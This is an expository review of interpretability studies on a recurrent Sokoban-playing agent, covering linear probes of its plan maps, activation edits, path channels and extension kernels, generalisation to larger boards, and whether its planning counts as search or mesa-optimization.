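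If the agent is about to play the correct eleven-move solution to the earlier small corridor level, the labels before its first move are as follows. U, D and R mean up, down and right, and a dash means never.

```
level       agent approach    box push
#######     #######           #######
#   ###     #URR###           #---###
#@$.$.#     #DRDR-#           #-R-R-#
#######     #######           #######
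```

The agent will go up and then right along the upper row, step down onto the empty target and push the right-hand box to the right. Its starting square has a D because the agent will return to it from above before the last push. On the second map, only the two squares that now hold boxes have a direction.

The labels change as the agent plays. After the first step up, the square it has just reached changes from U to L, because the agent will next enter that square moving left on its way back. If the agent were about to make the fatal push instead, the box map would contain a single R, under the left-hand box, because the other box would never move.

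The maps don't show the order of events. From its starting square, the agent could follow the approach map either up or to the right, since the labels on both neighbouring squares fit a step from there. The box map shows two pushes but not which comes first, and in this level the agent can win only if it makes them in the right order. Someone who knows the rules could work out that order, because pushing the left-hand box first would make the other push impossible.

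Bush and colleagues tested whether the network also stores a timed list of actions. They trained probes with 10,240 parameters on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than similar probes that read the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list, though it could still store a list in a form that a linear probe can't read. The formal definition of Taufeeque and colleagues allows for this, because it requires a probe to predict what the agent will do in a given future position, not the order of its moves.

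### How well simple probes read the maps

For each layer, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the cell state, the memory c in the DRC equations, after the last of the three ticks. A probe again scores each class by w_k · g. With five classes, a probe needs 160 weights if g contains the 32 numbers at one square, and 1,440 if g also contains the numbers at the eight surrounding squares. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels.

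Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Macro F1 avoids this problem by giving all five classes equal weight. The macro F1 scores in the table are averages of the published scores for each class. The last row is the baseline, in which the probes received the raw board instead of the hidden state.

| Input to the probe | Agent approach, 1 square | Agent approach, 3×3 squares | Box push, 1 square | Box push, 3×3 squares |
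| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 80% | 88% | 87% | 94% |
| Layer 2 | 86% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Layer 3 | 85% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Raw board | 23% | 46% | 25% | 52% |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly because its only input is the type of a single square, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. There are seven types, so it can give at most seven different answers. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison because it also receives the neighbouring walls and boxes, but it still scores only about half as high as probes of the hidden state.

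Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each label at the square it concerns. If the network spread the label over the surrounding squares, a probe that read all nine squares should do far better than a probe that read one. On the hidden state, the nine-square probe scores only 1 to 8 points higher. On the raw board, where the relevant walls and boxes do lie on neighbouring squares, it scores 24 points higher for agent approach and 27 points higher for box push.

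Part of this contrast arises because the hidden-state probes had less room to improve. At layer 1, adding the neighbouring activations closes about half the gap between the one-square box probe and a perfect score, so they contain useful information. The high one-square scores are more direct evidence of local storage. At layer 2, a probe using 32 numbers from a single square predicts box pushes with a score of 93 per cent.

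Other labels fitted less well or added little. When the probes no longer had to predict direction, just whether the agent would enter a square or push a box off it, their scores rose only slightly, so the network evidently stores the direction as well as the place. Bush and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would leave a square or a box would arrive. One-square probes then did moderately worse for the agent and slightly worse for boxes. This makes sense in Sokoban, where the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

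Beating the baseline doesn't show that the network plans. The baseline, a linear classifier that reads nine squares of the board, is weak, and a network that relied on good rules of thumb would beat it too. How the labels develop while the network computes is more informative.

### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board and watched them change over the first ticks and steps of an episode. They used hand-made levels that made the process easier to see, and focused on the arrows for boxes. In some levels, a chain of arrows started at a box and grew towards a target. In others, it started at a target and grew backwards until it met a box or a chain coming from one. Several chains could grow during the same tick, whereas an ordinary search program extends one position at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to a bidirectional search that works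 on many routes in parallel.

The network also revised its routes. In one level, the arrows first took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could go to no other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows led the other box to a different one.

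To test whether the network could respond to a change, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the episode had begun. In all five published examples, the arrows moved to another route. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in three examples but not in the other two. A search program that always returned the shortest route would have used every shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

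Bush and colleagues also removed the agent from the board. Arrows still connected the boxes to the targets, although in some levels they vanished after many steps. In Sokoban, the agent must get behind a box to push it, so a complete planner would need to know where the agent is. The network can evidently draw at least a rough route for a box without this information. In ordinary levels, the arrows for boxes also contained far fewer mistakes than those for the agent, and most mistakes in the agent's arrows concerned walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and adds the agent's movements where it needs them.

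These pictures are suggestive, but the researchers selected them, and they show only that arrows appear and disappear. A network could erase a blocked route because it has predicted the consequences of following it, or because a local rule suppresses arrows that lead into certain patterns. To tell which, we need to analyze the weights.

Measurements over many levels are less prone to cherry-picking. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks in those steps. The macro F1 score rose over these ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own network, where the unbroken chains of arrows starting at boxes also grew longer. The score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, although both groups treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. An agent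 that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well. The rise therefore shows that the plan is settling, and the extra levels solved after thinking steps show that the agent usually settles on a better plan.

Bush and colleagues then built levels that varied in how far ahead the agent had to look. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but this target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten squares long, and three steps when it was 14 squares long.

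In the longest corridors, the decoded labels show that during the delay, the agent's planned path at first leads straight into the near box, while another path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this second path reaches the target at the entrance, the agent's first planned move changes, and the agent pushes the near box out of the way instead. A corridor twelve squares longer took three more thinking steps, or nine ticks, so the path seems to grow a little faster than one square per tick.

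This is hard to explain with a fixed rule such as "never push a box into the mouth of a corridor", which would apply immediately whatever the corridor's length. The labels that spread from square to square represent the direction the agent will walk, and the decision changes when they arrive. This distinguishes them from a signal that only marked an unfinished box, which would also take longer to spread through a longer corridor.

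### Plans and thinking time during training

If the network uses these labels to plan, they should appear in training around when thinking steps begin to help. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, because the correct labels depend on how that copy plays. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved only when given five thinking steps. Copies with higher probe scores solved more of these additional levels, with a strong correlation at every layer. So did copies whose plans improved more between the first and fifteenth tick.

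But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two measures can rise together without one causing the other. The 50 copies come from a single training run and resemble their neighbours, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate networks would be. The probe scores might also have risen simply because the agent's play became more regular. Early in training, the agent moves erratically, so its later moves are hard to predict from its hidden state. Regular play is easier to predict, whether or not the agent plans.

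The second correlation is more specific because it concerns how much a plan improves during the extra ticks, not how skilled the network is overall. Still, a better test would compare networks that play equally well but differ in how clearly they represent their plans. If the networks with clearer plans gained more from thinking time, general skill could not explain the difference.

### Fifty moves ahead

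Many unfiltered levels need little foresight, so a probe could do well on them by predicting short, obvious pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the hard levels, which an agent can't solve greedily. For each square, a probe received 192 numbers: the outputs and cell states of all three layers. The researchers left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming.

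The box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 86.4 per cent and the agent-direction probe 72.3 per cent. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves even 50 steps ahead. For comparison, half the solutions to ordinary training levels take no more than 30 steps. The smaller DRC(1,1) reached only 72.3 per cent for boxes on medium levels. Its probe predicted short-term pushes well but was less accurate for distant ones, which is consistent with the network's weaker play.

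The 90 per cent figure is the share of moves that the probe found, and it does not account for the false arrows the probe drew. The F1 score accounts for both. Such a long forecast is remarkable because a linear probe can read it from one square at a time, without simulating the agent.

Search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, also requires a way to compare plans, so they looked for the value of a plan in the hidden state. They trained probes to predict the output of the network's value head, which estimates future reward. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer, while probes that read single squares explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent. If the network assigned a separate value to each candidate route, the single-square readings might have differed between routes, but they saw no such pattern.

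The whole-board probes don't need such values to succeed either. Averaging the activations over the board before probing worked almost as well, explaining at least 95.2 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes indirectly count the squares that the agent still has to visit. Each step has a fixed penalty, so this count almost determines the remaining reward.

They did find signs that the network considers alternatives one after another. In one level, the probe first predicted that a box would go down and to the right, and later predicted the different route that the agent took. They found no case of the network holding two complete plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them. However, the probe reports only the winning direction at each square, so it would hide two rival routes that crossed there. The network might also compare routes without giving either a number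 that a linear probe can read. This is one reason they have low confidence that the DRC does not search.

### Writing a new plan into the network

To test whether the labels affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a class's probe weights, w_k, to the cell state at chosen squares. They made 200 levels with a short and a long path from the agent to the boxes, and another 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to a target. Each set consists of 25 designs in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

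For comparison, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the average success rates over five probes of each kind.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
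| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked better at every layer, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, the standard deviation of their success rate was 38 points around an average of 28, so some random directions must have succeeded much more often than others. Almost any large disturbance along the short route may sometimes keep the agent off it.

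The intervention consisted mostly of closing the short route. Without the "never" weights, the success rate fell sharply for the agent's path but much less for box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network finds the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares and builds a box's route more by extending arrows. Very weak edits changed little, and very strong ones seemed to push the activations so far from their usual values that the agent no longer played properly.

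The researchers specified a direction at only one square of the long route, yet the agent followed the whole route and then completed the level. When they decoded the plan four steps after the start, its arrows also followed the long route. The edit didn't include the remaining moves, so the network had evidently worked out a new plan in response.

The earlier edits made the agent play worse than usual. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, in 200 more levels where a tempting push seals a corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking steps and most of them with extra steps. Instead of giving it more steps, the researchers wrote the missing part of the plan into its hidden state. They marked either the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would walk through, or the near box as one that would move out of the way. With suitable strengths and layers,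 either edit let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is stronger evidence than a forced detour, because an edit that merely confused the agent would be unlikely to help it solve a puzzle.

At layer 2, marking the agent's path was highly successful, but marking the box's route did no better than random edits. At layer 3, marking the box's route worked much better than marking the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and the planned pushes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so that a path written in after that point cannot change the pushes.

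### The same question on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that such levels are too simple, and tested their probes on about 24,000 cases from the hard levels. They also edited the hidden state more precisely. Adding w_k always raises the score for class k by the same amount, the squared length of w_k, even if the score is already high. Taufeeque and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to the activations h that lifts the score h · p to a chosen level α, where p is the list of the probe's weights:

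```
h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / |p|²
```

If the score is already above α, the activations don't change. Otherwise, they move along p, the direction in which the score rises fastest, until the score equals α. For example, if h is (1, 2), p is (3, 4) and α is 30, the score is 11 and has to rise by 19. The squared length of p is 25, so adding 19/25 of p gives (3.28, 5.04), whose score is exactly 30. Adding all of p would raise the score to 36, which is more than needed.

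They counted how often the agent's behaviour then changed to match the edit. In the "best case", they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
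| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist edits that would make the level unsolvable. For example, it avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to move away from that wall. If the network does override such edits, some of the failed edits are signs of lookahead.

However, the best-case figures add little support for this, because they are about what one would expect from having three tries. Three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3 per cent of the time would produce at least one success in 87 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent observed. The same calculation gives 20, 16 and 13 per cent for the other three probes, almost exactly their best-case results. Showing that the network resists bad pushes in particular would require comparing the success rate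 for directions that cause deadlocks with the rate for harmless ones.

The average of 49.3 per cent is more useful, and it is far higher than for the other probes, so the labels for boxes clearly influence what the agent does on difficult levels. But the edit fails about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they changed only the square where the box, target or agent currently stood, so the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. The network may have used the remaining labels to restore the old plan. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

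The two studies differ most on editing the agent's own path, which worked more than 90 per cent of the time for Bush and colleagues and 7.1 per cent of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. The levels probably explain much of this difference. In the hand-made levels, all the boxes lie in another part of the board and both paths lead there, so the plan for the boxes gives the agent no reason to prefer either path. In a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to walk. Changing one step of the path then contradicts the plan for the boxes, and the agent follows that plan instead of the edit.

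Taufeeque and colleagues saw both patterns in levels they made by hand. With one box and two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction on the first step decided which path it took. In other levels with several possible routes, editing the box directions had more influence. The two studies also measured success differently. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route throughout the episode and checked whether the agent took the long one, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether a local edit changed the corresponding move. The networks were different too, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

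### Information the network may not use

The next-box probe seems to read information that the network hardly uses. It predicts which box the agent will move next with an F1 score of 74.2 per cent, but editing the same information changes the agent's choice only 5.5 per cent of the time. Perhaps the network computes which box comes next from the two maps, and the probe reads a by-product.

Even within a single network, the layer where a probe is more accurate is not always the better place to intervene. In the nine-layer DRC(9,1), probes for the box plan were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the plan worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the later layers still contain the box plan but no longer change it, and mainly work out the agent's own moves.

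Failed edits are also ambiguous. The DRC represents its plan in all three layers and refreshes it at every tick, so the network may restore an edited label from elsewhere even if that label affects behaviour. An edit may also succeed when the label has no effect, if a large change to the activations alters behaviour in some other way. Random edits of the same size help to rule this out, so their high and variable success rate in the hand-made levels matters.

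Editing the labels shows that the agent uses the plan, but even a perfect intervention would not show whether the network found the plan by searching, since the imaginary network with its fixed rule would pass the same test. The delay in long corridors and the revision of blocked routes are better evidence against such a rule, because they concern how the plan forms.

### AI systems repeat the investigation

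Bush and colleagues chose their labels based on what they hoped to find. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the same problem to AI agents that lacked this guidance. They gave the agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether it forms internal plans, but not Bush and colleagues' paper or internet access. Six language-model agents from three companies worked for 300 rounds without human help in a research environment called Station, where they chose their own experiments and wrote papers for each other.

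Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original results into 11 findings. Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. It found 99 per cent of the results on probing, 64 per cent of those on how plans form and 60 per cent of those on interventions. It missed the finding that plans grow from boxes and targets at the same time. Two other AI research systems with the same materials and at least as much time for experiments recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings, mostly because they started with unsuitable labels.

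Station's success suggests that a researcher can discover the plan without already having the right two labels. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Chung is also an author of the original study, and some of the language models could have seen that study in training, since it appeared in April 2025. Du and Chung reply that the other two systems used the same models and still failed, and that a finding counted only if the report supported it with experiments. An automatic grader decided whether a finding met that standard, and agreed with an author of the original paper on 64 of 66 judgements.

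The score also mixes facts about the network with choices of method. One of the 11 findings requires a probe that reads a small area, and another requires a test on levels with a short and a long solution. An equally good experiment that used other methods would have lost points. The two-directional growth, however, is a claim about the network. Bush and colleagues support it mainly with sequences of pictures from levels they designed to show it, so an investigator who looked only at average scores could easily miss it.

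## How the weights build and prune a plan

The weights determine how the value at each square changes the values around it at every tick, so they can explain why a blocked route vanishes from the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced many of these effects in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of the paper that became *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined one at a time the 96 channels (32 per layer) of the DRC(3,3) from their 2024 study.

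### Path channels

Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 20 of the channels, a strong activation at a square means a box will later move from there in one particular direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent, and another 29 combine two or more directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next move, and they couldn't label the remaining 21.

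To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. For the box channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 66 per cent with the real activations, compared with 21 per cent for predictions from the current board alone. The labels therefore capture much of the information in these channels, but far from all of it.

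Some path channels are short-term and best predict moves in the next ten steps or so, while others are long-term and best predict later moves. Together they predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95 per cent. This means that if we pick one square where the move will happen and one where it won't, the first has the stronger activation more than 95 per cent of the time.

Having both short-term and long-term channels is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The short-term right channel is active at that square and keeps the input gate of the short-term down channel closed. Meanwhile, a long-term channel stores the down move. Once the first box has gone, the activation in the short-term right channel disappears, the gate opens and the down move passes into the short-term down channel.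 The probes decoded only one direction per square, so their maps left out some of what the network stores about the order of its moves.

The plan for the boxes also guides the agent. Since the agent stands one square behind any box it pushes, the network copies each box route into the agent channels with a shift of one square. The agent channels then add the route the agent walks to reach the box. Four more channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it.

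### How a route grows

One channel affects another through a kernel, here a 3×3 grid of weights that carries activation from a square to itself and its eight neighbours. The encoder's layers are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply them together with the gate weights they feed into. This gave 9×9 kernels that reach up to four squares from a box or target. The kernel for a "box right" channel activates squares to the right of a box, because a box moving right would cross them. A box moving right would also reach a target from its left, so the kernel activates those squares too, and a route can start from both the box and the target.

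Kernels in the recurrent layers then lengthen these segments. A box that goes right from one square will next be on the square to the right, so a linear extension kernel moves activation in the right channel one square to the right. Another kernel moves this activation to the left, which lengthens segments that began at a target. Turn extension kernels move activation from one direction's channel into another's, so a route can bend. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. With three layers, the filters could extend a route by up to three squares per tick, although in Bush and colleagues' long corridors, paths grew by little more than one square per tick.

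Walls, targets and boxes stop a route because the encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values there. These values usually cancel the extension. At a wall, however, the output gate can be strongly negative, which makes the end of the route negative. This is possible because the DRC's output gate ranges from −1 to 1, whereas an ordinary LSTM's never goes below zero. The extension kernels carry negative values in the same way as positive ones, so the network prunes a plan when the negative value travels back along the route and erases it.

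Two directions may also compete at the same square. The kernels connecting a short-term channel to itself are mostly positive, and those connecting it to the channels for other directions are mostly negative, so the strongest direction suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It does not involve the long-term channels, so a move planned for later can survive.

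The level below shows how these parts work together. The box has to go right twice and then down four times. The second map labels the squares, and D is a dead end.

```
#######      #######
###  ##      ###  ##
#@$   #      #@ABCD#
#### ##      ####E##
#### ##      ####F##
#### ##      ####G##
####.##      ####.##
#######      #######
```

The numbers in this example are made up, and its rules are much simpler than the network's. The encoder holds "right" at A and "down" at G at 1. Each value passes 80 per cent of itself along a straight line at the next tick, from A to B and from G up to F and E. The rules for C and D, in which everything on the right comes from the previous tick, are

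```
right at C = 0.8 × (right at B) + 0.8 × (right at D) − (down at C)
down at C  = 0.8 × (down at E) + 0.3 × (right at B) − (right at C)
right at D = −0.8 × (right at C)
```

Negative results at C count as zero. The 0.3 stands for the weaker turn kernel, the minus sign at D for the wall, and the subtractions at C for the competition between directions. The example leaves out the other two directions and the two squares above the corridor, which the agent needs to get behind the box.

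| Tick | Right: A | B | C | D | Down: C | E | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
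| 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

At tick 3, the route from the box reaches the corner, and going straight looks much better than turning. At tick 4, this route runs into the dead end and D becomes negative. The route from the target also reaches the corner then, but "right" is still strong enough to suppress "down". The negative value spreads back to C at tick 5, and "down" takes the lead. By tick 8, "right" has disappeared from C and the two halves form one route. Without the negative value from D, "down" would not take the lead until tick 7 or settle until tick 15.

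Taufeeque and colleagues show the same kind of pruning in a real 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can continue up or turn. It goes up, hits a wall, turns and hits another wall. Negative activation then spreads back along this branch, and the route turns at the junction instead. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network no longer backtracked and planned a route through the wall.

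The competition between directions was tested in a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. Both appeared on the first step, and "down" soon won because its channel reinforces itself slightly more. When the kernels connecting the two directions were set to zero, both routes stayed active.

The network also has to update its plan as the agent carries it out. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and any box it pushed, and sends the path channels a signal with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the move just made.

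### How strong the evidence is

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing their memory and, separately, that of the other channels. At every step, they replaced one group's activations with those it would have had if the network had started from nothing one step earlier. This removed older information but left recent computation intact. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they erased the memory of the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they erased that of the other 37. Part of the difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so they also tested random sets of 37 path channels. The solve rate then fell by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of the lasting memory. The network still solved some levels without this memory, presumably those that need only a few ticks of computation.

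They also edited individual channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and editing the agent channels in 53.2 per cent. The earlier probes had reached 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The agent channels score lower partly because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was pushing one. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels come so late in the computation that this result is weak evidence of planning.

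These scores have the same weakness as the best-case scores for the probes, because an edit counted as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions. By the same calculation, to reach these scores a single edit would need to work only about 48 per cent of the time for the box channels and 22 per cent for the agent channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues show clear extension patterns by averaging many kernels, but individual kernels are less regular than the account suggests. When they plot the kernels from one "box down" channel to another separately, many have the ideal pattern but most do not. The other weights may be noise that cancels out, or they may do something the account omits. One could test this by replacing every kernel with the ideal pattern and counting how many levels the network still solved.

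Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial and list behaviour they can't explain. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares instead of spreading in every direction. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network forms, even when the best plan stays the same. Some of the unlabelled channels also seem to matter more on difficult levels. The researchers call these influences heuristics, so the network evidently combines route-building with rules of thumb.

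The mechanism also appears in other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) agents, starting from different random weights, and labelled their channels automatically. They found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each, including both long-term and short-term ones. All four networks had linear extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The channel counts are rough because the automatic labelling had an F1 score of only 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels.

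Examining the kernels would also be useful in the missing experiment on the number of training levels, because an agent that had memorized its solutions would not need weights that extend a route one square at a time.

The researchers also measured when the competition between directions appeared in training. They compared the average weight from a direction to itself ("self") with the average weight from one direction to another ("cross"):

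```
(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)
```

This score rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1 per cent of training. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a rapid transition, but the score makes the change look sharper than it was. It equals +1 whenever the self weights are positive and the cross weights negative, however small they are, and the weights kept growing for the rest of training.

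The pattern formed while the agent was seeing mostly new levels, since 19 million steps allow only about 21 steps for each of the 900,000 levels. This fits the idea that variety favours general methods, but the same pattern might also appear early in an agent that sees fewer levels.

### Larger boards

Each kernel applies the same weights to every square, so the route-building should work on a board of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's fixed-size output layers with linear probes that read the next action at each square of the last layer. They combined these readings using the average, the maximum and the share that were positive. The replacement has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000, and its action matched that of the original layers 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels.

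With this simple output, the network solved 221 of 486 published levels that fit on a 10×10 board, 38 of 203 larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 larger in both. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training levels, and some had three to four times as many boxes. It solved only 13 per cent of the levels larger in both dimensions, but people designed many of these to be difficult, and the replacement output often chose a different move from the original. The result is still good evidence that the network did not rely on memorized board positions, because it had never seen a board of this size.

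To test size separately from difficulty, Taufeeque and colleagues built simple zig-zag levels in which the agent pushes boxes through a series of long vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it got. It pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

The later analysis of the weights suggests why. The activation weakens as a route grows, and it fades out after 10 to 15 squares. Thinking steps don't help because it fades before reaching the other end. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying all the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level used to show pruning, which the unmodified network had solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30.

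The paper gives two different values for the factor that worked on the 40×40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

A made-up example shows how much the factor matters. If each extension passes on 80 per cent of the activation, only about 4 per cent is left after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent after 15 squares, so a route can grow much longer before the signal fades. Scaling by 1.4 raises it to 112 per cent, so stray activations grow as well as real routes, and negative values may no longer be able to erase the stray ones.

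This repair shows that the weights contain a more general method than the original network could use, and that fading activation limited the network. It is weaker evidence for the exact account of the kernels, because scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the hidden state. The other channels must also help maintain long routes.

The failure at 16×16 also shows a limit of the 900,000 training levels, which varied in layout but not in size. Nothing in training rewarded kernels strong enough for longer routes. The network learned rules that apply on any board, but its weights were suited to the board size it trained on.

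### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues thought that the network's planning strongly resembled a parallel search from both boxes and targets. The kernels support this description. Separate kernels extend routes forwards and backwards, and each acts on every square at once, so many routes can grow in the same tick. Bush and colleagues suggest that searching from both ends may explain how the DRC can compete with agents that have forward search built in. If a route takes 20 pushes and each end grows by one square per tick, the two halves meet after about ten ticks, whereas a route growing from one end needs 20.

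Parallel growth may also explain why the DRC's thinking time was so weakly related to the number of positions A* expanded. If the DRC explores several wrong turns at once, its thinking time should depend more on the length of the route.

Finding a route for a single box looks like search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which allows partial plans and evaluation by heuristics or an incomplete model. The network generates segments that it later rejects, and its extension kernels predict where each push would leave the box. Dead ends lower the value of the segments that lead to them, and the network takes the strongest direction. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, partly because they had found no values attached to rival plans.

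The strength of a path channel depends on whether a route is connected and unobstructed, not on how much reward it would bring. The 2024 probes may have failed to detect this because they tested for estimates of future reward.

Some standard search algorithms never compare complete routes. Breadth-first search on a grid can spread outwards from the start and stop when it reaches the goal. It finds the shortest route because that is the first to arrive. The DRC doesn't compare complete routes either. It only settles a competition at each square and, similarly, the route that connects to the target first usually wins. Unlike breadth-first search, it can miss routes, because it is biased towards straight lines and suppresses alternatives early.

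It is much less clear that the network searches for a solution to the whole level. A conventional Sokoban search considers the complete board position at each step, including where earlier pushes have left every box. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of this kind in the DRC, which builds a route for each box separately. Separate routes may not be enough in a level like the small corridor one, where each route is obvious and the only problem is which box to push first.

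The network often gets the order right, and its long-term channels let it store different moves for the same square. But Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how or when the network switches between boxes. Consistent with the known kernels, the network could be predicting the effects of different orders, or it could be detecting conflicts between routes and applying a learned rule about which box should wait.

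The weights also blur the contrast between heuristics and lookahead. "If a box goes right from here, consider the next square to the right" is a local rule that applies everywhere, like "never push a box into a corner". Applying the first rule once involves hardly any lookahead, but repeating it can build a route of 50 moves. It takes only a few weights, because a kernel between two channels has just nine. In terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this kind of search would be easy to build in a network that repeats the same local operation, so even moderate variety in the puzzles might be enough to favour it.

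Taufeeque and colleagues became more cautious about the word "search" between the two versions of their paper. They put "learned search", "transition model" and "value function" in the first version's title, and compared the network's activations to a value function in its abstract. The final title names only the path channels and extension kernels. In the final abstract, they write that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", describe the algorithm as "planning-like" and no longer mention a value function, though an appendix still relates parts of the network to the components of a search algorithm. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues refer to "sort of a value function".

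The experiments behind the main claims stayed largely the same, so mostly the interpretation changed. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. "Part of" a transition model is accurate because the kernels encode how a push moves one box but not all the push's consequences, such as which other boxes it traps.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

The researchers were bolder about whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself optimizes for some internal objective. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues had already called it "the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found", although their paper on the same work doubted that the network searches. They then presented their analysis of the weights as proof that agent-like mesa-optimizers exist, citing the planning process and what they regard as its learned value function, and kept this claim in the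 final version.

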